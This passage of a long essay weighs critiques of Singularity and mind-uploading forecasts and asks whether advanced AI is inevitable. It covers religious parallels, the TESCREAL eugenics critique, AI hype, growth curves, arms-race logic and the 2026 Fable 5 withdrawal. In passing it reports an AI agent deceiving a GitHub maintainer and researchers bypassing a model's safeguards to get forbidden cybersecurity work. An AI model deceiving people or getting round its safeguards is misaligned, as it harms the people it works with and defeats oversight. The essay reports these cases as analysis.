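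Neuroscientists also disagree. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* presents the views of six MIT researchers. Ila Fiete thinks that moving consciousness could be possible. Alan Jasanoff says that even a complete map of the brain would not easily explain why experience feels like anything. Caitlin Lienkaemper thinks a detailed simulation might be conscious, but she does not think she would be alive in a meaningful way as thoughts on a computer, because she is her body as much as her thoughts. Better scanning would not answer her objection, because it concerns what she values rather than what a machine can do.

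How much the uncertainty matters depends on who is choosing. A healthy forty-year-old woman who undergoes a destructive scan risks about forty years of life on a disputed theory of identity, whereas a man with a few days to live risks only those days. If the upload is someone else, he loses little, and if Parfit is right he gains a good deal, provided that the upload's life is worth living.

Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, thinks most people are wrong to refuse uploading. In *Killed by Bad Philosophy* he imagines grandchildren in 2110 who wonder why an earlier generation refused to have their brains preserved and uploaded. They decide that their grandparents died because they could not accept that they were physical machines. He is right that people who refuse lose something if uploading works. But a person can fully accept that they are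 a physical machine and still conclude that a second machine built to the same plan would not be them.

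## The objection that the story is religion, ideology or salesmanship

Critics ask why anyone believes the offer of survival that Hayworth wondered why so many people turn down. Some answer that the story is Christian hope in technical language, others trace it to the eugenics movement, and others regard it as advertising. These objections mainly concern the people who tell the story, and it would take a further argument to show that their forecasts are wrong.

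### Heaven without God

The historian David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), argued that Western engineering has had a religious purpose since the Middle Ages, when monks hoped that the useful arts would restore the likeness to God that Adam lost. The Frailest Thing's blog post *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* quotes him insisting that he meant this "literally and historically". In his chapter on AI, Noble found that its pioneers were often fixed on a godlike, bodiless intelligence as a step towards personal immortality.

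Alan Turing, one of Noble's examples, partly fits his pattern. As a student grieving for a school friend, Turing wrote that when a body dies its spirit finds a new one. But his 1950 paper on thinking machines mentions souls only to answer an objection. *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, a 1998 review in *In Trust*, praises Noble's history but complains that he sometimes strains to fit everything into his pattern.

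In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the American scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2010) compared Moravec's and Kurzweil's books with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. Both groups of writers feel like strangers in the present world, expect a new one soon, and expect new bodies to live in it. The ancient writers see evil and sin as the enemy, while the modern ones see slow learning, forgetting and death that way. The order of events is also similar. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem arrives, and in Moravec's books, robots keep people in a "comfortable tribalism" before minds leave their bodies. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?*, Geraci told a reporter that the modern writers "slide out God" and put laws of science in his place.

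A resemblance is weaker evidence than a borrowing, and the main parallels differ in how much borrowing anyone has shown:

| Theme | Ancient apocalypses | The hopeful version | Evidence of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| End time | God will soon defeat evil and found a new kingdom | Machines equal people in 2029, and the Singularity follows in 2045 | Some for the idea of a cosmic goal, none for the dates, which come from charts |
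| New body | The faithful receive glorified, angelic bodies | Minds move into robot bodies and later virtual ones | Little; science fiction is the better-documented source |
| Immortality | God raises the dead to eternal life | Backups preserve the living, and simulations recreate the dead | Some for recreating the dead, little for backups |
| The elect | Only the righteous enter the kingdom | The rich or the long-lived get there first | None, and Kurzweil expects everyone else to follow |

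The best-documented borrowing from religion begins with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who believed that evolution was leading to a union of all minds with God, which he called the Omega Point. In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler recast the Omega Point in terms of computation, and Moravec drew on their version. Steinhart (2008) traces this line in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism* and remarks that many transhumanists work with Teilhard's scheme without knowing where it came from. Kurzweil holds a weaker form, in which evolution moves towards "our conception of God" without ever reaching it. Fisher and Severini (2025) recall in *Making AI Inevitable* that he answered "Not yet" when a documentary-maker asked him whether God exists.

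The American essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn traces the history of transhumanism in a 2017 Guardian essay that the Oxford Martin School reposted. She read Kurzweil in 2006, a few years after she had dropped out of Bible school and lost her faith. Her teachers had divided history into stages, with the last about to begin, and she found the same story in Kurzweil's epochs. Her history runs from Dante, whose English translator used the word "transhuman" in 1814, to Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian ascetic who wanted science to raise the dead, and then to Teilhard and the biologist Julian Huxley. In her account, Huxley's "transhumanism" of 1951 was Teilhard's vision without the religion.

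The historian Ingrid Dunér (2025) examined Teilhard's influence on Huxley in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*. Huxley admired Teilhard, introduced the English edition of his main book and borrowed some of his vocabulary, perhaps including "transhuman". But Huxley had held the ideas themselves for decades before they met. He called God an "erroneous hypothesis" in 1951, and the next year he refused an article by Teilhard because it wasn't scientific enough. Teilhard found Huxley's faith in humanity "rather boyish". Dunér thinks Teilhard energised Huxley but was probably not the main influence on him.

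Some of Teilhard's resemblance to Kurzweil comes from modern writers restating his ideas in later terms. Steinhart says openly that he replaces Teilhard's "consciousness" with "computation" and sorts Teilhard's epochs into Kurzweil's six. O'Gieblyn describes the Omega Point as an "intelligence explosion", which is Good's phrase. The theologian Ilia Delio, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Ultrahumanism*, objects that Teilhard did not want to escape biological limits through technology.

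Two groups can also arrive at similar ideas separately. O'Gieblyn points out that early Christians argued about whether the body would rise or only the soul, and that transhumanists now argue about whether an upload is enough, as if the question were new. But anyone who hopes to survive death must keep the old body, get a new one or do without one, so the same argument would probably arise without any contact between the groups. Chinese emperors took elixirs of immortality without any Christian influence. Geraci's comparison with Japan is better evidence that culture matters. Shinto priests there held rites for new factory robots, and a leading roboticist said that Japanese people see a robot as "a friend or partner". Geraci admits that he has little evidence from other countries.

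Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy, and Noble's own chapters show why it is a mistake. He found religious longing in atomic weapons, space exploration and genetic engineering as well as in AI, yet the bombs exploded, astronauts walked on the Moon, and geneticists now edit genes. Geraci avoided the fallacy in 2010 by arguing that the theology deserves attention whether or not the predictions are accurate, because it affects what governments and companies fund.

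About eight years later, Geraci made a more direct argument in *Engineering Prophecies*. He pointed out that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true and asked why anyone should believe the latest. This is a reasonable appeal to a track record, but he conceded that progress in computing, unlike a religious vision, can be charted. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) describes the Panacea Society, an English sect that believed the Garden of Eden had been in Bedford. Its last member died in 2012, still waiting for Jesus to join her there, with no way to measure how close his return was. Kurzweil's forecasts, by contrast, have intermediate steps that people can check, which is a considerable difference. Geraci also doubted that Kurzweil's work at Google, which then consisted of suggesting quick replies to emails, was leading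 to godlike machines. AI systems are closer to that now that they can do a good deal of freelance work.

Critics also compare the fearful version of the story to religion. Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, finds "threats of damnation" in the technology world. The best-known is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Crockford (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, uses one term for both the belief in a new golden age and the belief in humanity's destruction. Because the term covers opposite forecasts, it cannot help anyone choose between them, though it is useful to a historian of movements.

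The religious reading counts against the forecasts only if someone can show that religious longing determines the predicted dates. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, once noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload themselves put the date at about the time they would turn 70. Kurzweil roughly fits this pattern, since he will be 84 in 2032, the year he predicts for escape velocity. But when Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in 2012, they found no general tendency for forecasters to expect it just before their own deaths. Hope may well have affected some individuals' dates, especially for the end of ageing, where the evidence is thin, but it does not explain the forecasts of the field as a whole.

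Some transhumanists share this worry. James Hughes, a sociologist who co-founded the think tank IEET with Bostrom, warned in 2008 that millennial expectations distort judgement. They can make people too hopeful or too frightened, or convince them that nothing anyone does will change what happens. Forecasters can use his warning more than the charge that the story is religion, because they can look for these errors and correct them.

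### Descent from eugenics

Syed Mustafa Ali, who contributed to the symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduced, complained that Geraci had left out race and colonialism. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made both subjects central to their critique. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR after leaving Google in a dispute over a paper, and Torres is a philosopher who once belonged to the movements they now criticise. In an April 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres argued that the drive to build artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do almost any mental task, grew out of "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

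Gebru and Torres call the movements behind it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was a libertarian form of transhumanism that began in California in the late 1980s. Singularitarians await the Singularity, and cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe. Rationalists are the community around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres think that AI's builders have inherited the eugenicists' ambition to improve humanity, which eugenicists pursued through breeding, and their prejudices, including racism and contempt for disabled people. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces those who promise utopia and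 those who predict doom to the same origins. Orlowski likewise complained that the two sides in the BBC film shared their main premise.

Part of transhumanism's descent from eugenics is well documented. Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and proposed that couples use sperm from selected donors. Dunér finds that his wish to improve human beings biologically continued among the transhumanists of the 1980s and 1990s, who seldom mentioned him. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks briefly discusses "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intellectually able people will have more children, though he expected genetic engineering to make the question irrelevant. In 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996.

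Dunér also notes that governments forced eugenics on people, whereas later transhumanists usually wanted individuals to choose their own enhancements, and she thinks it would be wrong to treat the two as the same. Her book mostly leaves AI aside, so the further step, from transhumanism to the AI companies, rests on the movements' overlapping members and ideas. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has nothing to do with heredity.

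Ozy Brennan objected in the magazine Asterisk in 2024 that Torres treats people who take part in the same conversations as if they all held the same beliefs. An effective altruist can worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Hughes and the computer scientist Eli Sennesh had complained a year earlier that the acronym works like a conspiracy theory and ignores a long left-wing tradition of hope in technology. Gebru and Torres can fairly answer that the movements share founders, donors and websites. But shared donors do not make seven movements one ideology, and most of the paper's criticism of AI companies would be just as serious without the acronym.

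Even if the forecasts' ancestry were fully traced, it would not show that they are wrong. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed correlation and regression, and statisticians who despise his politics use both every day. The ancestry would matter if a forecast relied on an idea that eugenicists got wrong. One such idea may be that intelligence is a single quantity on which everyone can be ranked. In 2023 Microsoft researchers who saw "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper statement that also contained a defence of claims about race and IQ. If intelligence is not a single quantity, Kurzweil's millionfold increase in intelligence has no clear meaning. Good's argument would still work if intelligence were a hundred unrelated skills, because he required only that a machine surpass people in each intellectual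 activity, including the design of machines.

The paper's practical advice does not depend on the history either. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, so that they can write safety protocols for them. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, stresses their objection to a system with "undefined" applications. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what will cross it, but nobody can list everything a general intelligence will do. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose circle Gebru and Torres regard as part of the problem, also think nobody should build such a system now.

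Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, combines the religious and ideological readings in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He thinks technological salvation appeals to billionaires because it reduces every problem to a technical one, justifies the endless growth of their companies and promises escape from all limits, including death. Kritik Bakis' *Adam Becker; The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, a sympathetic review, lists Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the Oxford longtermists among Becker's targets and says a "lust for power and control" unites them. That describes Yudkowsky poorly, because he wants governments to forbid the technology that would supposedly give him power.

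Becker has a stronger argument when he says that no exponential growth lasts forever. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. If that grew by 3 per cent a year, it would equal the Sun's output in roughly a thousand years. This is a good objection to Kurzweil's expectation that intelligence will go on to fill the universe, but a much weaker one to his predictions for nearer dates, since 3 per cent growth until 2045 would raise energy use by only about three quarters.

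### Promise and doom as advertising

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, published *The AI Con* in 2025. They argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a collection of different technologies, and that companies use it to sell automation that often works badly and to threaten workers with replacement. They see warnings of human extinction as part of the sales pitch, because the warnings make the products seem powerful and therefore attractive to investors. They also argue that these warnings draw lawmakers' attention away from the harm that existing systems do. In January 2020, for example, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, because face recognition software had wrongly matched him to a shop's security video.

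In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) suggests that talk of general intelligence persists partly because of "the business motives of economic actors" and partly because of science fiction. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, its web page about the 2024 paper, DAIR mocks chief executives who promise utopia "any day now" in return for seven trillion dollars, a figure it takes from Sam Altman. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, suspects that some chief executives instead warn of danger because they want regulations that would protect them from smaller competitors.

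The suspicion has some support. In 2022 OpenAI lobbied European officials to keep its general-purpose systems out of the strictly regulated category of the EU's AI Act. In May 2023 Altman signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. A company gives up nothing by issuing a general warning, so it's fair to give the warning little weight when the same company resists specific rules.

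The same reasoning counts in favour of people whose warnings go against their own interests. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for an international ban that would destroy most of the value of the leading AI companies, and a book about human extinction is unlikely to attract those companies' investors. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later let him keep them. He then led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario with earlier dates than Kurzweil's. Some of the employees who spoke to Axios wanted their own companies to stop training.

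Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that outsiders often dismiss artificial general intelligence as "a marketing ploy", while the engineers working on it treat it as "an entirely serious goal". Sincere people can still be wrong, and someone who has spent a career on a goal has reasons other than money to think it important. But Good published his argument when there were no AI companies to advertise. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, a year after the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and he did not lengthen his forecasts to match investors' pessimism.

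The claim about distraction is harder to judge. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, ten months after the extinction statement, and most of the law concerns present uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. That suggests lawmakers can attend to both present harms and extinction risk, though nobody knows what they would have done without the statement. Williams's arrest is a good reason to regulate face recognition whether superintelligence is five years away or impossible.

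Financial interest would count against the forecasts if they became more modest once the forecasters had nothing to gain, or if the products could not do what their sellers said. Hinton's and Kokotajlo's forecasts did not become more modest, but two cases are too few to settle the question. Whether the products work is the more important part of Bender and Hanna's argument, because it concerns what the machines can do rather than why people promote them. That part was stronger a few years ago. In 2025 Rehak still classed every existing system as narrow AI, useful only for the task its designers had in mind, but the agent that deceived a maintainer on GitHub did something its designers had not planned. Much AI software is still worse than its advertising. That is a reason to doubt the advertisements, but separate measurements of what the systems can do are available.

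A successful sales pitch can also help make a forecast come true. Fisher and Severini point out that companies and governments that believe general intelligence is coming have a reason to build it first. They therefore spend more on it, which probably brings it closer and seems to confirm the belief. Investors' enthusiasm can speed up the building of computers, but it cannot make an impossible machine work.

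## Is the outcome inevitable?

If investors' belief can bring the machines closer, what happens depends at least partly on what people decide. Promoters of the story tend to deny this, as they did in the BBC film's publicity and Diamandis's newsletter. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil offers his law of accelerating returns as proof that the Singularity is "not just likely but inevitable".

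Claims that the outcome is inevitable rest on three arguments. The first is that hardware will keep improving along its past curve, the second is that rivalry between companies and governments will drive development, and the third is that the whole history of the universe is heading in one direction. These arguments are largely independent, since hardware progress could slow while the rivalry continued, and rivals could agree to stop while hardware went on improving. All three are about machines, and even a sound argument for ultra-intelligent machines would leave uploading in doubt, because companies and governments would have little reason to compete at copying minds if ordinary AI could do the work that emulated people would have done.

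### The law of accelerating returns

In his New Scientist article, Kurzweil assumed that the pace of innovation doubles every decade. He had already given his reasons in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). He argued that people use the best methods from one stage of a technology to create the next, so progress speeds up further progress. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, which increases the rate of growth. Any particular method, such as putting ever smaller transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, but people then switch to a new approach and exponential growth continues.

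Kurzweil's main example is computers. Engineers had moved from the mechanical calculators of the 1890 American census to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought in 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that growth had accelerated. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. In his view, Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, described only the fifth technology in a series. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and another technology to take over.

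In *One Half an Argument*, his reply to Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil described technological growth as a cascade of S-curves. Each technology starts slowly, grows fast and levels off as its potential runs out, and the next one continues the growth. Lanier had suspected him of choosing machines that fitted the curve he wanted. Kurzweil answered that the trend became clearer as he added more machines.

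That is a fair answer about the past. But the last step of the law, that a new method always turns up in time, is a generalisation from four changes of method in one industry, and it doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Air travel followed a similar pattern for decades. Jets replaced propellers, and in 1976 Concorde began carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound. Engineers had found the next method, but airlines could not run it profitably. They retired Concorde in 2003, and people now cross the Atlantic about as fast as they did in 1960. Kurzweil could reply that fares kept falling and that price is the better measure. Perhaps it is, but if defenders of the law can change the measure whenever a curve flattens, no flat curve can count as evidence against it.

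### Growth with a ceiling

Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts for businesses, is Kurzweil's most persistent critic and also one of his sources of data. Modis recalls that *Horizon* found even his publications "too speculative" when it was considering a programme on the subject. *Horizon*'s 2006 film gave Kurzweil a leading part.

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that exponential growth is always the early part of an S-curve. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply slowly while there are few of them to breed, fastest when the field is half full, and slowly again as the grass runs out. In mathematical terms, the rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. Suppose that one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year without limit, while another starts in the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000:

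| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the two differ by 3 per cent, which is less than the error in most measurements of technological progress. With a ceiling of a million, the figure for year 5 would also round to 32. Someone with only the first five years of data could not tell whether there was a ceiling or where it was.

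Modis calculates that people who can recognise a 15 per cent difference between the two curves will notice the bend when growth has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling. In the example this happens shortly after year 7, when fewer than three doublings remain. If a curve follows Modis's pattern and shows no sign of bending, it will therefore grow at least another sevenfold, but the data can't show that it will grow more than that. In 2005 Kurzweil's forecast of hardware parity required a ten-millionfold rise in the computing power that $1,000 could buy.

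Kurzweil accepts that every exponential trend ends, but thinks the ones he describes will end only after the Singularity. He argues that a cascade of new technologies can delay the leveling off. Modis replies that cascades level off too. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and Italians built their railways in three waves. In both cases the bursts together formed one large S-curve. Both men therefore expect an S-curve but disagree about how high its ceiling is, which neither can determine from the graph of growth so far.

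The human brain is a better clue than any graph to whether machines can match human intelligence. It runs on about 20 watts, so matter can support human intelligence with very little power. Unless Jaeger and Nicolelis are right that computers cannot do what brains do, it would be odd if computers could never reach what evolution achieved with slow, noisy cells. This is a good reason to expect that parity is possible, whether or not the law of accelerating returns holds, but it is no basis for predicting when.

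Modis's own forecasts show how easy it is to put the ceiling too low. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the number of Americans online and concluded that it had already reached its ceiling, at 72 per cent of the population. Fisher and Severini put the figure at about 92 per cent in early 2025. Modis expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent, and it is now more than twice that. He allowed that a new wave of growth might follow after about a decade, but smartphones, the sort of new method that Kurzweil's law predicts, arrived within a few years. In 2012 he thought that at most an eightfold increase in transistors remained, a limit that chipmakers passed within ten years.

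Modis's failed forecasts do not show that growth is unlimited. Internet use must level off somewhere below 100 per cent, as he said, but he was wrong about the level. A forecaster who cannot predict the limit on internet use is in no position to declare that the Singularity cannot happen.

### The rising cost of new ideas

In a 2020 paper called "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues tested whether progress makes further progress easier. They divided the growth rate of productivity by the number of researchers to measure how much each researcher contributes. If new tools made the next discovery easier, as Kurzweil supposes, this measure should rise. Fisher and Severini report that it may instead be halving about every 13 years. The 2020 paper's best-known example is one Kurzweil also uses, the doubling of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that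 doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Fisher and Severini rightly consider this bad news for people who expect accelerating growth. It is less of a problem for steady exponential growth, since transistor counts kept doubling. Chipmakers made up for the harder problems by hiring more people, and Kurzweil's law includes the expectation that money will flow into a technology that works. But a curve that rises only because companies choose to spend more each year is not much like a law of nature. The spending also has limits. To offset a halving of research productivity every 13 years, the number of researchers has to double every 13 years. After a century that would require about 200 times as many researchers, more than any population can supply.

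If AI systems can do research, their number depends on how many computers companies build, which can grow much faster than the number of trained scientists. That is Good's intelligence explosion. Bloom's figures neither support it nor rule it out, but they do show that each new machine researcher will find the remaining problems harder than the last one did. Nobody knows whether the machines will multiply and improve fast enough to make up for this.

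The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini also cite, argues that AI will not outperform people where nobody has good information about the right answer, because it learns from records of what people do. This may hold for management, where results are hard to measure, but it doesn't hold in general, because a system can also learn by trial and error. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself, then won 100 games out of 100 against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

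### Destiny

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) makes his most ambitious argument, dividing the history of the universe into six epochs. In each epoch, evolution uses the methods of the previous one to build something more complex. Atoms led to DNA, DNA to brains, and brains to technology. In the fifth epoch, technology merges with human intelligence, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and turns "dumb" matter into computers. He calls this "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe".

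Kurzweil's evidence is a chart that plots how long ago each great event happened, such as the origin of life or the invention of printing, against how long the next one took to follow. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the time by ten, and the points fall close to a straight line. To show that he hadn't picked events to suit himself, he made the same plot from fifteen lists by other people and from a set of 28 milestones that Modis had distilled from such lists.

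Modis admits that the lists are weak. One was a class assignment that a biology professor had put online, another had no dates until Modis added them, and a third consisted of his own guesses. A friend once told him that he should have included Facebook, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. He also suggests that the acceleration may be an illusion, because people remember recent events better than distant ones.

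This objection is stronger than Modis's tone suggests, because the chart would probably look the same if there were no acceleration. Suppose a historian remembers about as many great events from the past ten years as from the ninety before that, or from the nine hundred before those. The gaps between events will then shrink steadily towards the present, and the points will lie on a straight line. A historian with the same habits in 1900 would have drawn the same line, with events appearing to speed up towards 1900.

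Modis also fitted curves to the milestones, and some of the predictions can now be checked. The exponential curve put the next two great events in 2009 and 2015. It gave a new milestone every six days by 2022 and an infinite amount of change within a year after that, which did not happen. The S-curve put the next two events in 2033 and 2078. Modis had warned that the method could be wrong by more than twenty years, and the S-curve has not clearly proved more accurate. If later historians count ChatGPT, released in late 2022, as a milestone comparable to the internet, both curves got the date of the next milestone wrong by ten years or more.

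Even a real trend towards complexity would not make intelligence inevitable. Life on Earth is about four billion years old and has produced one species that builds computers, while bacteria have survived without brains the whole time. Kurzweil himself treats the Singularity as certain but leaves open whether it will turn out well. He writes that it will also strengthen people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations, "so its full story has not yet been written".

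### Competition

Vinge based his argument on competition rather than a law of history. In 1993 he wrote that if the Singularity "can happen, it will". He argued that work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a country that forbids it ensures that somebody else gets it first. He used the same reasoning against building safety rules into the machine. Rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and competition would favour more dangerous machines.

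An example with invented numbers shows what this argument depends on. Two governments each decide whether to build a superintelligence. If only one builds it, that government gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both build one, neither pulls ahead and each loses 5 from the race. Any superintelligence also has some chance of causing a catastrophe in which everyone loses 100.

If the rival is building, the danger exists whatever you do. Joining the race loses 5 and staying out loses 10, so it is better to join, however frightened you are. If the rival is holding back, building gains 10 but creates the danger, so it is worth doing only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 per cent. Governments in deadly fear would put the chance higher. Two such governments will each do what they expect the other to do, so they could both build or both hold back.

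Vinge's conclusion therefore does not follow from fear and advantage alone. Each government must also believe that its rival will not stop, and so must already believe that the outcome is inevitable. Fisher and Severini say that this belief feeds the race, but in the example it can determine whether there is a race at all.

Vinge could answer that governments won't agree about the danger. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent will build the machines regardless of what others do, and more frightened governments will then have a reason to build them too. Rivals also have little reason to trust a promise to hold back unless they can check it. These problems are serious, but they are common in arms control, and people have sometimes overcome them.

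### Technologies that people have held back

Kurzweil doesn't think moral objections make any difference. *Responses to contrarianism in AI* quotes him as comparing ethical debates to stones in a stream, and as saying in 2020 that none had delayed a technology "for one week".

Human cloning is the clearest case against him. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first sheep cloned from an adult animal, in 1997, and scientists in Shanghai announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Dozens of countries forbid it, though the United States has no federal law against it. In 2002 a company founded by a religious sect claimed to have cloned a human but never offered proof. Something similar happened with embryo gene editing. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, scientists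 around the world condemned the experiment and did not rush to follow him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

Vinge could fairly say that cloning offers almost no competitive advantage. A clone starts as a baby, takes about twenty years to grow up, and may not share the original's talents. The interesting cases are those in which holding back required a sacrifice or a rival cheated.

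President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and three years later governments agreed on a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest programme in history, as Vinge would have predicted. But the United States did not restart its own programme in response, largely because its commanders thought germs were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them in 2026. South Africa built six and then dismantled them, and many other countries could have built them but decided not to.

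This record is encouraging for anyone who wants to limit the spread of a technology, but less so for anyone who wants to prevent it altogether, because nine countries have the bomb. The fearful version of the story would come true if even one superintelligence escaped control.

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly partly because enriched uranium is hard to make and the factories are hard to hide. Advanced AI also needs rare equipment. Only a few companies can make the best chips, and the data centers that house them use as much electricity as a city. A government could monitor the chip makers and data centers, but it could do little about a model that has already been published, because the developer no longer controls it (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Restraint therefore looks more practical for future models than for existing ones.

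Modis also believes in restraint, but he thinks it happens by itself. His main example is deaths on American roads, which stayed at around 24 a year per 100,000 people from the mid-1920s even as the number of cars grew. He concludes that society unconsciously holds such dangers at a level it can tolerate. In his view, campaigners such as Ralph Nader, who attacked car makers in the 1960s, only carry out what would have happened anyway. He calls environmentalists who oppose nuclear power "puppets" of deeper forces.

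The American death rate from car accidents has since fallen to about 12 per 100,000, half of Modis's supposed equilibrium, although Americans drive far more than they did in the 1960s. He attributes the early part of the fall to people flying instead of driving, but seat belts, airbags, laws against drunk driving and better emergency care are more likely causes, and people had to campaign for most of them. Modis replaces Kurzweil's inevitable progress with an inevitable correction of dangers, which leaves people just as little to do.

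### The withdrawals of June 2026

Vinge's claim about governments had its closest test in 2026, when the United States, home of most of the leading companies, acted against a model that officials thought dangerous. Italy's data protection authority had forced ChatGPT offline for about a month in 2023, but over privacy and only within Italy. On 2 June 2026 the Trump administration, which had opposed restrictions on AI, ordered its agencies to design a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models. Ten days later, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the Commerce Department used a private letter to force Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful public model, offline three days after its release.

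Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. They used export controls, which normally govern sales of goods and software abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related, more restricted Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic argued that other companies' models could already do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed.

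The suspension of Fable 5 lasted nineteen days, until 1 July, longer than Kurzweil's one week. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that in late June the Commerce Department let only a list of major American firms and government agencies use Mythos 5 again. At about the same time, OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved users.

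These events show that a government can withdraw a leading company's leading product within hours, even against its own stated policy and at some commercial cost. Vinge did not expect that. But the government restricted who could use the models and did not stop anyone from building better ones, and by December Anthropic had released Fable 5.2. Officials also let their own agencies back in before the public, as one would expect from Vinge's argument, since a government that values the advantage will want to keep it for itself.

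Arguments about competition appeared at once. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American models could slow innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. The administration continued anyway. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials finished the review scheme in early August without publishing it, and considers it "voluntary" in name only. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) explains that outsiders do not even know which models the scheme covers. Secret rules can restrain the companies that receive them, but they cannot reassure a rival government that cannot know what they forbid.

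In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain warning traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. The magazine Reason argued that it would criminalize today's AI. Congress has not passed it, and Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. If Congress passed the act, it would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so Vinge's objection would apply in full until other countries agreed to something similar. The bill is still evidence against the strongest form of inevitability, under which no elected politician who understood the race would propose leaving it.

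### Beliefs about history

Fisher and Severini think disputes of this kind are mostly not about technology. They divide participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who do not. In their view, the two camps disagree about whether something other than a living brain can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether innovation overcomes obstacles faster than new ones appear. Their answers depend on how they think history works, and no experiment settles the questions.

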